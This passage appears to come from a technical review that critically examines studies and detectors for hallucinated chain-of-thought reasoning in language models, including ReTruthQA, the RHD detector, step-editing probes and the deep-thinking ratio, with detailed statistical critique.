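"Resisting" may be too strong a word. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, but a 14-billion-parameter distillation wrote the continuations, and the smaller model may contain less information about RFCs. The hallucinated traces also contained about seven false claims each, and the correction addressed only one. A correction saying that RFC 3866 has nothing to do with email headers doesn't identify the document that RFC 3866 replaced. In one example, the continuation incorporated the correction and dropped a later false claim as a result, but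 its answer was still wrong because other errors remained.

The experiment also needed continuations from the same cut with no correction inserted. Some traces might recover just because the model gets a second attempt, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 22.5% is due to the corrections.

The researchers also did the reverse, inserting a false statement early in 30 correct traces. Sometimes the falsehood reached the final answer. In other cases the model rejected it immediately, or accepted it and reasoned with it for a few steps before abandoning it.

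### How existing detectors did on these traces

Lu and colleagues tried seven published detectors on their data. These are the results for three that read signals inside the model and for the two best that compare repeated samples:

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logit entropy | How evenly the next-token probabilities are spread | 0.53 |
| Attention strength | How much attention each token pays to itself | 0.46 |
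| Spectral entropy | How the hidden states vary across directions | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Whether other sampled answers support each sentence | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | How much answers to questions about a claim differ in meaning | 0.85 |

The internal signals did no better than guessing. Spectral entropy detected 92% of the hallucinated cases, but its overall accuracy was 62%, so it must have raised many false alarms. Semantic entropy did much better and doesn't need access to activations, although it could take two hours to process a 1,014-token text.

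This result is too narrow to support a conclusion about activations in general. The detectors were tested on the 14-billion-parameter distillation, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, so the activations came from a model reading another model's reasoning. Even if DeepSeek-R1's hidden states held some sign of conflict while it was inventing the title of RFC 3866, the distillation's hidden states might not have. The seven detectors also included neither the Reasoning Score nor a probe trained on reasoning traces.

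### Rewriting a single step

All these experiments assume that the written steps affect the answer. If a model reaches its answer some other way, an error in the text would be harmless. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this assumption by taking solutions with correct answers, changing one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. In arithmetic, they changed a number or an operator. In other tasks, their changes included confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one and reversing a conclusion.

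In the baker's problem, the step 12 + 15 = 27 might become 12 + 19 = 31. Jia and Mu sort what happens next into these classes:

- **Silent bypass:** the model carries on as if the step still said 27.
- **Self-correction:** it points out that the problem says 15, and fixes the sum.
- **Error propagation:** it follows the changed step and gives a wrong answer.

They ran the experiment on two ordinary instruction-tuned models and on the 7B DeepSeek distillation that Sun and colleagues used. The table gives the share of continuations that propagated the error. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

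| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek distillation, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps matter more when a task is harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from Gemma, where they could hold the type of change fixed. Numerical changes led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a hard arithmetic task. Adding one to a number did about as much harm as doubling it. Early changes did more harm than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%), which fits the stronger effect of early corrections in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

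The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. When two people labelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they found error propagation in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. The human figure was still higher than those for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the ranking of the three benchmarks did not change.

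The DeepSeek distillation propagated far fewer errors, and Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning gave it a habit of checking. But for this model, they edited only the numbered solution it writes after its long reasoning. If the original reasoning was still in its context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone planted an error in the middle of a long trace, which is the case that matters for hallucinated reasoning.

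### What the probes learned

Jia and Mu then trained probes to predict the outcome from hidden states taken just before, at and just after the changed step. For the DeepSeek distillation, they had 1,194 clearly labelled continuations. The best probe predicted the correct one of three outcomes 69.9% of the time, and accuracy was between 60% and 70% across the model's 28 layers. A probe that only separated error propagation from the other outcomes reached 89.4% accuracy.

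The three classes were far from equal in size, so the 33% expected from random guessing is a weak baseline. Silent bypass made up between 41% and 84% of the DeepSeek continuations, depending on the dataset, so a classifier that always answered "bypass" might do quite well. Error propagation never exceeded 16.8% on any dataset. Always answering "no propagation" would therefore be right at least 83% of the time on the full set of 1,603 continuations, which makes the 89.4% less impressive. The exact baseline for the 1,194 is uncertain because the researchers had removed the borderline cases. On Gemma, for which they report baselines, the three-class probe reached 75.3%, about 8 percentage points better than always choosing the largest class.

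An earlier version of the Gemma probe reached 99.9%, but its labels came from simple rules, such as counting the word "wait" as a sign of self-correction. Some of the planted sentences contained such words, so the labels partly depended on which type of change the researchers had made, and the probe had learned to recognise the type of change. When a language model assigned the labels instead, the same probe on the same hidden states reached only 75.0%.

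The new labels have problems too. Jia and Mu gave the judging model four different prompts, and it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of Gemma's non-propagating continuations as silent bypass, depending on the prompt. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of 500 cases, but their consensus matched the study's original three-way labels on only 76.0%, though it matched on whether the error had propagated in 96.2%. The GSM-NoOp result warrants caution as well, because "misled" is also a judgment about how a model treated some text, and Sun and colleagues got it from one model with one prompt.

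Even a perfect probe of this kind would not be an error detector. Every changed step in the data was meant to be wrong, so the probe had no sound steps from which to tell it apart. It predicts what the model will do with an error, which is closer to the recoverability label than to step validity. (It also seems to be a poor handle on the model's behaviour, because pushing the activations along the probes' directions mostly failed to change the outcome.)

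Jia and Mu also tested whether the logit lens's scores for answer tokens separated the outcomes in Gemma. The average gap was negligible, at 0.017. This doesn't refute the Reasoning Score, which compares whole distributions over many tokens, and Gemma is not a reasoning model. But the probes detected information in those hidden states that this use of the lens missed.

### Planted errors and natural ones

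Planting an error lets the researcher change one thing and keep the rest the same. If a model answers 27, and then answers 31 after someone changes a 15 to a 19, the change very likely caused the new answer. Causes are harder to isolate in a natural wrong trace, because the question may be hard, the model may lack a fact, and a step may be false, all at once. Removing the false step may then not correct the answer. The researcher also knows where a planted error is, whereas human annotators and rollouts often disagree about where the error is in a natural trace.

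However, the model did not make the planted error. If a researcher types in the 19, the hidden states show how the model processes a mistake in its input. A detector could do well on such data by noticing text that the model would have been unlikely to write. Jia and Mu admit that no model would spontaneously write some of their insertions. When a model makes a natural error, it has assigned those words enough probability to write them, so a detector that relies on surprise would get little signal.

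Starting from correct solutions also leaves out an important kind of error, mistakes that come from missing knowledge, like the false title of RFC 3866. These only appear in natural traces, because the model has already shown that it can solve the problems used in the experiments and always has a right answer to return to. Lu and colleagues found that corrections took effect more often, and fewer hallucinations remained afterward, when the errors had been planted in the question than when the model had produced them unprompted. The two groups contained different kinds of questions, so this only suggests that planted errors are easier to correct.

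GSM-NoOp falls in between, which is its strength. The researchers plant the distraction, but the model writes the misled step, so the activations come from its own mistake. Sun and colleagues lost part of this advantage by discarding the wrong answers. A stronger version would keep the problems that the model reliably solves without the extra sentence but gets wrong with it, and then check whether the Reasoning Score drops at the step where the model subtracts the four loaves.

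## Comparing sound and hallucinated traces

To study errors that a model makes by itself, Sun and colleagues collected right and wrong traces for the same questions in a dataset called ReTruthQA. They then compared how the Reasoning Score and the model's attention change over each trace. They report three differences and combine them into a detector called RHD (reasoning hallucination detection).

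### How ReTruthQA selects errors that persuade

The questions come from existing tests. The maths questions are from MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, and two American contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The science questions are from GPQA, a doctoral-level multiple-choice test written by specialists in physics, chemistry and biology. The rest are multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, which require combining several facts. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each question from the 7B and 14B DeepSeek distillations.

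A trace counted as hallucinated only if at least 15 of 16 rollouts failed from some step onward. The researchers used a form of binary search to find that step. They cut the trace near the middle and sampled continuations. If these often succeeded, they searched the later half next, and otherwise the earlier half. For a 64-step trace, this takes about six cuts and 96 rollouts, compared with 1,024 rollouts to test every step. The method assumes that a model does not recover once its reasoning has gone wrong, but reasoning models sometimes do.

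A model can pick the right option on a science question by luck, so a correct trace on these questions counted as truthful only if more than 90% of its rollouts were also correct.

GPT-4o-mini then filtered out the plainly illogical traces. Its prompt covered both whether the reasoning was logically sound and whether it led to a correct solution. A coherent argument for a wrong answer should meet only the first criterion. If GPT-4o-mini detected the wrong answer, it might give a low score to the kind of trace the dataset was meant to contain. The filter therefore probably favours traces whose errors GPT-4o-mini failed to detect.

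Finally, two people with at least undergraduate training in computer science read the borderline cases. They had three minutes for each multi-hop trace, five for maths and eight for science. If a reader found no error in that time and the trace was wrong, it went into the dataset as a hallucination. The aim was to keep only errors that mislead people.

The time limits were very short for traces that typically ran to 2,000 or 3,000 words. The researchers assumed a reading speed of 200 to 300 words a minute, and even at 300, a 2,000-word trace takes almost seven minutes. Unless the multi-hop and maths traces were much shorter, readers could not finish them, and a trace with an error near the end could count as persuasive because nobody had read that far. This would also make long traces more common among the hallucinated ones. On the science questions, a computer scientist might miss a mistake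 that a chemist would see immediately.

The finished dataset contains these questions and traces:

| Subject | Questions | Traces | Truthful traces per question | Hallucinated traces per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 57 | 417 | 3.35 | 3.96 |
| Science | 88 | 541 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
| Multi-hop | 184 | 1,186 | 2.74 | 3.70 |

In this design, both kinds of trace answer the same questions, which mostly removes the differences in topic or difficulty that complicated Lu and colleagues' comparisons. For the test of single traces, the researchers kept exactly one truthful and one hallucinated trace per question, so a detector that only recognised hard questions would do no better than chance.

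ReTruthQA includes only questions the model can sometimes get right. If a model had never learned the century-year exception to the leap-year rule, it would answer 29 in nearly all of its 20 attempts, and ReTruthQA would leave the question out for lack of truthful traces. Like the experiments that start from correct solutions, it therefore provides little evidence about errors caused by missing knowledge.

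### Early fluctuation

Hallucinated traces tend to start unevenly, with deep and shallow steps following one another. Sun and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the early steps' Reasoning Scores divided by their mean $\mu$:

$$\text{CV}(C) = \frac{\sigma(R_{\text{early}})}{\mu(R_{\text{early}})}.$$

Suppose the early steps of a trace score 1, 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is 0.07. If they score 0.3, 2.5, 0.6 and 2.0, the mean is 1.35, the standard deviation is 0.92 and the coefficient is 0.68. Dividing by the mean cancels any constant factor, so multiplying all the scores by 100,000 doesn't change the coefficient.

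In ReTruthQA, the coefficient averaged 0.239 in hallucinated traces and 0.150 in truthful ones. For steps that score about 3, these averages correspond to typical deviations of 0.72 and 0.45. The difference was statistically significant in all three subjects, although the test treats traces as independent and several came from each question. The averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, which depends on the spread within each group.

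Step length could produce the same pattern. A step's score is the average of its token scores, and an average over few tokens varies more than one over many. Suppose the token scores in a trace vary independently, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The coefficient of variation of the step scores would be about 0.03 with 400-token steps and about 0.13 with 25-token steps. The researchers cut traces at words such as "But" and "Hmm", so a trace with many of these words near the beginning has shorter steps there. The higher coefficient might therefore reflect the number of hesitation words, which anyone could count without looking at activations. Recomputing the coefficient with steps of equal length would show whether step length explains the pattern.

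Sun and colleagues propose instead that the score jumps because the model detects an inconsistency between its early steps and starts checking. To test this, they collected sets of three consecutive steps. The stable sets came from truthful traces and had nearly constant scores, while the rising sets came from hallucinated traces and ended with a jump. GPT-4o judged the first two steps to be consistent with each other significantly more often in the stable sets.

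But the researchers used the prompt to judge whether a step introduced a new solution approach or continued the previous one, and they counted a new approach as inconsistent. A model can change its approach without contradicting itself, for example by working out the length of February 1900 from the leap-year rule and then counting the days on a calendar. It can also contradict itself within the same approach, by writing "1900 was a leap year" and then "1900 was not a leap year, because 4 divides it". The test supports the finding that sharp rises often follow a change of approach, but it does not show that the model detected a contradiction.

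### Late attention to suspect steps

In line 4 of the leap-year trace, the model returns to the faulty rule from line 1 and uses it to check the answer. Sun and colleagues find a similar pattern in hallucinated traces, where late steps attend more to suspect earlier steps. A step is suspect if its Reasoning Score is in the lowest quarter (shallow) or above 4 (overthinking).

If $a_{ki}$ is the attention that step $k$ pays to an earlier step $i$, $L$ is the set of late steps and $B$ is the set of suspect steps, the attention score is, in outline,

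$$\text{AttnScore}(C) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k\in L}\frac{\sum_{i\in B,\,i<k} a_{ki}}{\sum_{i<k} a_{ki}}.$$

Suppose line 4 is the only late step, and its attention to the first three lines is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trace scores 0.6 if only line 1 is suspect and 0.1 if only line 3 is. The attention values come from the odd-numbered layers between 1 and 13.

The attention score averaged 0.382 for hallucinated traces and 0.307 for truthful ones. Some of this comes from how the score is defined. If the lowest quarter is taken within each trace, a model that spread its attention evenly over steps would score at least 0.25. A trace with many scores above 4 has a larger set of suspect steps, so its attention score would rise even if the model's attention did not change. A score of 4 is not extreme, since steps that the distraction had not misled averaged 3.27 in the experiment with distracting sentences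 in school maths problems. Showing that late steps attend disproportionately to suspect ones would require comparing the attention score with the share of earlier text that the suspect steps take up.

A "suspect" step is also not necessarily wrong. A short statement such as "February usually has 28 days" may score low because it is so familiar, and a sound argument may depend on it. Useful steps also tend to receive more attention. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) labelled the steps of maths traces from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, as informative, irrelevant or repetitive. Attention from the last token of the answer was about three times as high for informative steps as for irrelevant ones, and twice as high as for repetitive ones. A high attention score may therefore mean that a trace relies heavily on its most familiar steps, which is a problem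 only if one of them is false.

### Depth and perplexity

The remaining pattern concerns the perplexity of overthinking steps. For a step $c_k$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(c_k) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|c_k|}\sum_{t\in c_k}\ln p(t)\Big),$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$. Overthinking steps combine high scores with high perplexity, a reversal of the usual relation, and Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "spurious verification". On this view, training that rewards only the final answer teaches models to go through the motions of checking.

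They measure the pattern with the Pearson correlation between the scores $R_k$ and the perplexities $P_k$ of a trace's steps:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (R_k-\bar R)(P_k-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (R_k-\bar R)^2\,\sum_k (P_k-\bar P)^2}}.$$

If a three-step trace has scores of 2, 3 and 5 and perplexities of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.9, the correlation between the two is 0.84. Changing the last perplexity to 1.4 makes the correlation −0.98, so one overthinking step can determine the sign in a short trace.

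The evidence for the pattern is that overthinking steps following a sharp rise had an average perplexity of 1.872, compared with 1.499 for the final steps of the stable sets. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.53 and 0.67. But the overthinking steps came from hallucinated traces and the stable ones from truthful traces. If models assign lower probabilities to their tokens when they hallucinate, this difference would appear even if it were unrelated to depth. Comparing overthinking steps from hallucinated traces with equally high-scoring steps from truthful ones would separate the two explanations.

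The finding that overthinking steps often spoil a correct step depends on GPT-4o, which was given only a step and the known answer and labeled whether the two were consistent. This works well for steps that state a result, but less well for intermediate steps. For example, 4 × 475 = 1900 is true, but it neither agrees nor disagrees with an answer of 28.

### The combined detector

RHD adds up four quantities, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more:

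$$H(C) = \alpha_1\,\text{Avg}(R) + \alpha_2\,\text{CV}(C) + \alpha_3\,\text{AttnScore}(C) + \alpha_4\,r.$$

Avg(R) is the average Reasoning Score over the whole trace, and a higher $H$ means that the trace is more suspect. The table gives AUROCs on the 7B model's traces for RHD and some of the methods the researchers compared it with:

| Detector | What it uses | Maths | Science | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
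| RHD | Reasoning Scores, attention, perplexity | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement with other sampled answers | 0.773 | 0.682 | 0.689 |
| EigenScore | Spread of hidden states across sampled answers | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | The text of the trace | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | The text, with training on labelled steps | 0.556 | 0.569 | 0.542 |
| Length | Length of the trace | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |

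RHD came first on maths and multi-hop questions, and GPT-4o on science. On the 14B model's traces, RHD did better than the alternatives in this second table in every subject, and on maths it also beat GPT-4o, which reached 0.660:

| Detector | Maths | Science | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHD | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.726 |
| EigenScore | 0.671 | 0.615 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.542 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
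| Length | 0.518 | 0.581 | 0.597 |

Judging traces one at a time by their length worked little better than guessing, so RHD cannot have reached these figures just by picking out long traces. RHD also needs only the trace, while SelfCheckGPT and EigenScore need several more answers to the same question.

The margins are small for the amount of data. With 57 pairs of traces, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation. The true value for maths on the 7B model could easily lie between 0.72 and 0.88, a range that includes the results of SelfCheckGPT, EigenScore and GPT-4o. All the detectors judged similar traces, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than this range suggests, but a lead of 0.025 over SelfCheckGPT is still weak evidence that the method is better. The multi-hop results are based on more questions and deserve more confidence.

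The comparison also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini had already removed failed traces whose faults it could detect in the text, and human readers had let through borderline errors that they overlooked. The remaining errors had therefore been selected for being hard to find by reading, which is how GPT-4o, a closely related model, had to find them. No filter removed errors that were easy to find in activations. The results show that internal signals can help detect errors that survive such a filter, but not that they beat reading on wrong traces in general. They are even weaker evidence about what a more recent model would find, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

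The weak results of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are harder to explain. It is a process reward model trained to score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, yet on the 14B model's traces it did much better on science than on maths. It may be less accurate on long traces that contain self-corrections, as Yang and colleagues found with other step verifiers, but that should affect science traces too.

One of RHD's figures changed before publication. For the 7B model on science, the 2025 paper gives 0.653, which put RHD behind both GPT-4o and SelfCheckGPT. An unsigned summary of the ICLR paper by Sun and colleagues gives 0.719, which puts it ahead of both. RHD's figures for the other two subjects are unchanged in the summary, as are all the figures for GPT-4o, SelfCheckGPT and EigenScore. A corrected error or a new choice of weights could explain the change.

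### Twelve sets of weights

The weights could well matter, because RHD does not have one fixed set. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each of the four weights, which makes 14,641 combinations. They chose a separate combination for each subject, each model and each of two tasks (judging single traces, and ranking several traces of one question). These are the six sets behind the AUROCs:

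| Traces | Average depth | Early fluctuation | Late attention | Depth–perplexity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, science | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7B, multi-hop | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14B, maths | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 14B, science | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 14B, multi-hop | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Average depth has a weight of zero in five of these six sets, and in seven of all twelve. For the 7B model on multi-hop questions, RHD is the attention score multiplied by 0.3, so it ranks the traces in the same order as the attention score alone. Attention has some weight in every row, and fluctuation in half of them. Both depend on the Reasoning Score, but neither is based on the assumption that deeper reasoning is better. Fluctuation measures how uneven the score is, and attention measures reliance on steps with very high or very low scores.

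Where average depth has a nonzero weight, greater depth makes a trace more suspect. In the bottom row, depth almost certainly has the largest effect on $H$. If the 14B model's depth scores are on a similar scale to the 7B model's, with typical values around 3, a change of half a point in average depth moves $H$ by 0.5. The attention score can't exceed 1, so with a weight of 0.1 it can't move $H$ by more than 0.1. The AUROC of 0.726 in this row therefore comes mainly from treating deeper traces as worse. This fits badly with the claim that the depth score picks out genuine reasoning, and better with the account in which late changes accompany the recall of facts, because a model that gets a multi-hop question wrong may go through many names and dates first.

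A weight of zero is also ambiguous. Because the formula allows no negative weights, it cannot treat depth as a sign of soundness. The search would have set the weight to zero whether deeper traces were more often right or depth carried no information. Allowing weights from −1 to 1 would have distinguished these cases and directly tested the score's main claim.

The researchers chose the weights by two-fold validation, which normally means choosing weights on one half of the questions, measuring performance on the other half, and then swapping the halves. For maths, each half has fewer than 30 questions, which is few for choosing among thousands of combinations. The procedure would also normally produce two sets of weights per task, but the researchers report only one. If they picked the combination with the best average over both halves and reported that average, their results overstate performance,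 because they chose and tested the weights on the same questions.

The researchers varied the weights on maths and multi-hop questions and found that performance changed only modestly, which suggests that the detector's results depend less on a lucky choice of weights. However, this check also used the same questions. The researchers had found the patterns themselves in ReTruthQA too, and set the cutoffs in their definitions by looking at cases. A stricter test would fix the patterns, cutoffs and weights on one collection of questions and then evaluate the detector on a new one.

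The weights also give little reason to think that RHD detects a common mechanism. The two models share a training method and answered the same types of question, but on multi-hop questions one detector uses only attention and the other uses mostly average depth. Sun and colleagues suggest that the patterns vary by subject, but this doesn't explain why two models differ so much on the same subject. Choosing the weights on a small sample would explain that difference.

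### Ranking several traces

The detectors also ranked all the traces of a question, since someone who has sampled several answers might only want to know which to trust. On the multi-hop questions with the 7B model, RHD scored 0.766 and GPT-4o scored 0.404 on the strictest measure, which is supposed to be the share of questions where the most suspect hallucinated trace ranks above every truthful one. Longer answers to the same question are more often wrong, so trace length did much better here than at judging single traces. It scored 0.511 on the same multi-hop questions and 0.579 on science, where RHD scored 0.621.

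The published definitions do not quite match the reported scores. One measure is the share of hallucinated traces that rank above every truthful one. Any question with such a trace counts as a success on the strictest measure, so the average share per question should never exceed the score on the strictest measure. On the 14B model's maths traces, however, RHD scored 0.464 on the share and 0.369 on the strictest measure, and many other detectors also scored higher on the share.

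Whether 0.369 is a good result depends on how success is defined. Under the definition as written, a random order would succeed on roughly 54% of maths questions, because that is the proportion of hallucinated traces, and 0.369 would be worse than random. If the researchers instead chose one hallucinated trace per question in advance, a random order would succeed on about 23%, and 0.369 would be a modest success. The second reading seems more likely, but this is a guess.

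The decimals also suggest that the methods did not all rank the same questions. To four decimals, RHD's score of 0.7660 matches 36 out of 47 but no whole number out of 77. UQAC, a method that estimates uncertainty from attention, scored 0.6623, which matches 51 out of 77 but no whole number out of 47. This isn't conclusive, because averaging over folds or repeated runs could also produce these scores. If the question sets did differ, part of RHD's lead could come from easier questions.

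Sun and colleagues also removed one quantity at a time to see what each contributed to the ranking. For the 7B model, removing early fluctuation lowered the strictest measure from 0.621 to 0.448 on science questions, and removing attention lowered it from 0.766 to 0.638 on multi-hop questions. Removing fluctuation made much less difference on maths, where the measure fell from 0.659 to 0.636. That looks like a difference of one question, with 28 successes out of 44 instead of 29.

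The results for the 14B model are less consistent. Removing each of the four quantities in three subjects gives twelve comparisons. On the strictest measure, six show a drop, three show no change and three show an improvement. Removing average depth raised the result on science from 0.667 to 0.724, but its reported weight there was already zero, so removing it shouldn't have changed anything. Either the reported weights are not the ones the researchers used in this experiment, or something else varied between the runs.

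### RHD on other models

Fang and colleagues provide a more independent check of RHD, because they used it as a baseline for their own method. They tested it on two models that were not used to develop it, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation based on Llama. The questions covered general knowledge, maths, programming and multi-hop reasoning, and the multi-hop set drew on the same four sources as ReTruthQA. They counted a trace as hallucinated if a larger Qwen model judged its final answer to be wrong.

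Fang and colleagues report these AUROCs for RHD, with EigenScore and perplexity for comparison:

| Questions | RHD, Qwen3-8B | EigenScore, Qwen3-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B | RHD, Llama 8B | EigenScore, Llama 8B | Perplexity, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.581 | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.453 | 0.528 |
| Maths | 0.642 | 0.553 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| Programming | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.552 | 0.694 |
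| Multi-hop | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.630 | 0.581 | 0.551 |

RHD was better than EigenScore in seven of the eight comparisons, so its advantage over that method seems real. But it scored far lower than on ReTruthQA, and it averaged about the same as perplexity (0.607 against 0.601). On ReTruthQA's 7B traces, RHD beat perplexity by about 0.1 in every subject. Perplexity needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, not hidden states from several layers or attention weights.

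Several things could have put RHD at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues ran every baseline with the default settings from its original paper, and they list RHD as a method that needs no labelled examples. But RHD needs labelled examples to choose its weights, and with twelve published sets, its default is unclear. The cutoff of 4 for overthinking also may not suit the new models, particularly the Llama-based one, which has a different vocabulary.

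The labels also differed in that any wrong final answer counted, including those that followed from visible blunders or from errors the model would usually have corrected in another attempt. RHD's three patterns come from traces with persuasive errors that the model could not recover from, and they may be less common in ordinary failures. But someone using a detector will normally face the full range of failures, from a model RHD's developers never studied, and will have few labelled traces for choosing new weights. For them, the figures of 0.57 to 0.65 are a better guide to RHD's performance than the 0.798 on ReTruthQA's maths questions.

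## Whether deeper computation goes with correct answers

Sun and colleagues' detector, RHD, mostly did not use the average depth of a trace, and where it did, it treated greater depth as a sign of error. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use nearly the same signal but reach the opposite conclusion. They measure the share of tokens whose predictions keep changing until the last few layers, and report that traces with a larger share are more often correct.

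### How the deep-thinking ratio works

The method applies the logit lens after every layer and computes $D_{t,l}$, the JSD between layer $l$'s prediction for token $t$ and the final layer's. It then takes the smallest divergence reached so far,

$$\bar D_{t,l} = \min_{j\le l} D_{t,j},$$

and finds the first layer at which this running minimum is 0.5 or less. That layer is the token's settling layer, $c_t$. A token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in the last 15% of the model's $L$ layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of these tokens among all $T$ tokens of the trace:

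$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L\rceil\big].$$

In a ten-layer model, 0.85 × 10 rounds up to 9, so only layers 9 and 10 count as late. The table gives invented divergences for two tokens:

| Layer | Token A | Running minimum | Token B | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
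| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token A settles at layer 9, so it is a deep-thinking token. Token B settles at layer 4 and counts as shallow, even though its prediction moves away again and returns only at layer 9. This could happen in the leap-year trace if an early layer predicted "29", the middle layers switched to "28" and a late layer switched back. A measure of revision should detect that change. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every later layer. Token B then settles at layer 9 and counts as deep.

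Chen and colleagues appear to measure JSD in bits, so the divergences here run from 0 to 1. They also tried a threshold of 0.75. In natural units, that threshold would exceed the maximum JSD of about 0.693, so every token would have settled at the first layer.

A threshold of 0.5 bits is lenient. In the earlier three-word example, layer 20's JSD of 0.223 is only 0.32 bits, so the deep-thinking ratio would count the token as settled by layer 20, although the model had yet to change its answer from "28" to "29". A switch from 90% on "28" to 90% on "29", with the rest split evenly, gives 0.67 bits and would count as a revision. The ratio therefore counts only large late changes, whereas the Reasoning Score adds up small ones too.

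### Thirty-two correlations

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion parameters), each run at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The other two were a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from two American mathematics contests, AIME (2024 and 2025) and HMMT (2025), and from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test. Each variant answered each question 25 times.

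For each pairing of model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses by deep-thinking ratio, divided them into five equal bins and computed the accuracy in each bin. They report the Pearson correlation between ratio and accuracy across the bins. They did the same for other measures, including the number of tokens and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal for all words. These are the averages of the reported correlations:

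| Questions | Deep-thinking ratio | Self-certainty | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.449 | 0.506 | −0.741 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.695 | 0.617 | −0.536 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.737 | 0.549 | −0.545 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.868 | 0.749 | −0.554 |
| All | 0.687 | 0.605 | −0.594 |

Accuracy correlated positively with the ratio in 30 of the 32 pairings. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024, where the correlation was −0.192 for the smaller GPT-OSS model on its medium setting and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The Qwen result is hard to explain, because the same model's correlation was 0.855 on AIME 2025. Its four confidence measures also correlated negatively with accuracy on AIME 2024.

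*Think Deep, Not Just Long*, accepted as a poster in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, claims in its plain-language summary for the conference that the ratio tracks correct answers far more reliably than length does. This is true if one expects longer traces to be better. But a user could instead prefer short traces, which gives an average correlation of 0.594, compared with 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio. Most of that gap comes from the four pairings that use the larger GPT-OSS model on its low setting, where longer responses were usually better. Without them, preferring short traces averages 0.746 and the ratio averages 0.677.

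Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection, calling reversed length a post hoc adjustment that captures no principled notion of thinking effort. That matters for understanding what the model is doing, but reversed length is still a serious alternative for picking out wrong traces, because it does about as well and needs no extra computation.

### What five bins hide

A correlation across five bins measures how closely the averages follow a straight line, but not how steep the line is. If the bins have evenly spaced ratios, the correlation is 1 whether their accuracies are 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74% or 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%. A detector that used only a trace's bin would have an AUROC of 0.52 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Chen and colleagues report no AUROC for the ratio, so readers cannot compare their correlation of 0.687 with the figures for RHD.

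A correlation based on five points is also noisy. Unrelated data often produce values around 0.5, and a single correlation must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Twelve of the 32 correlations exceed that threshold. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the reported figures are averages over 30 random seeds, but it is a reason for caution about any one pairing.

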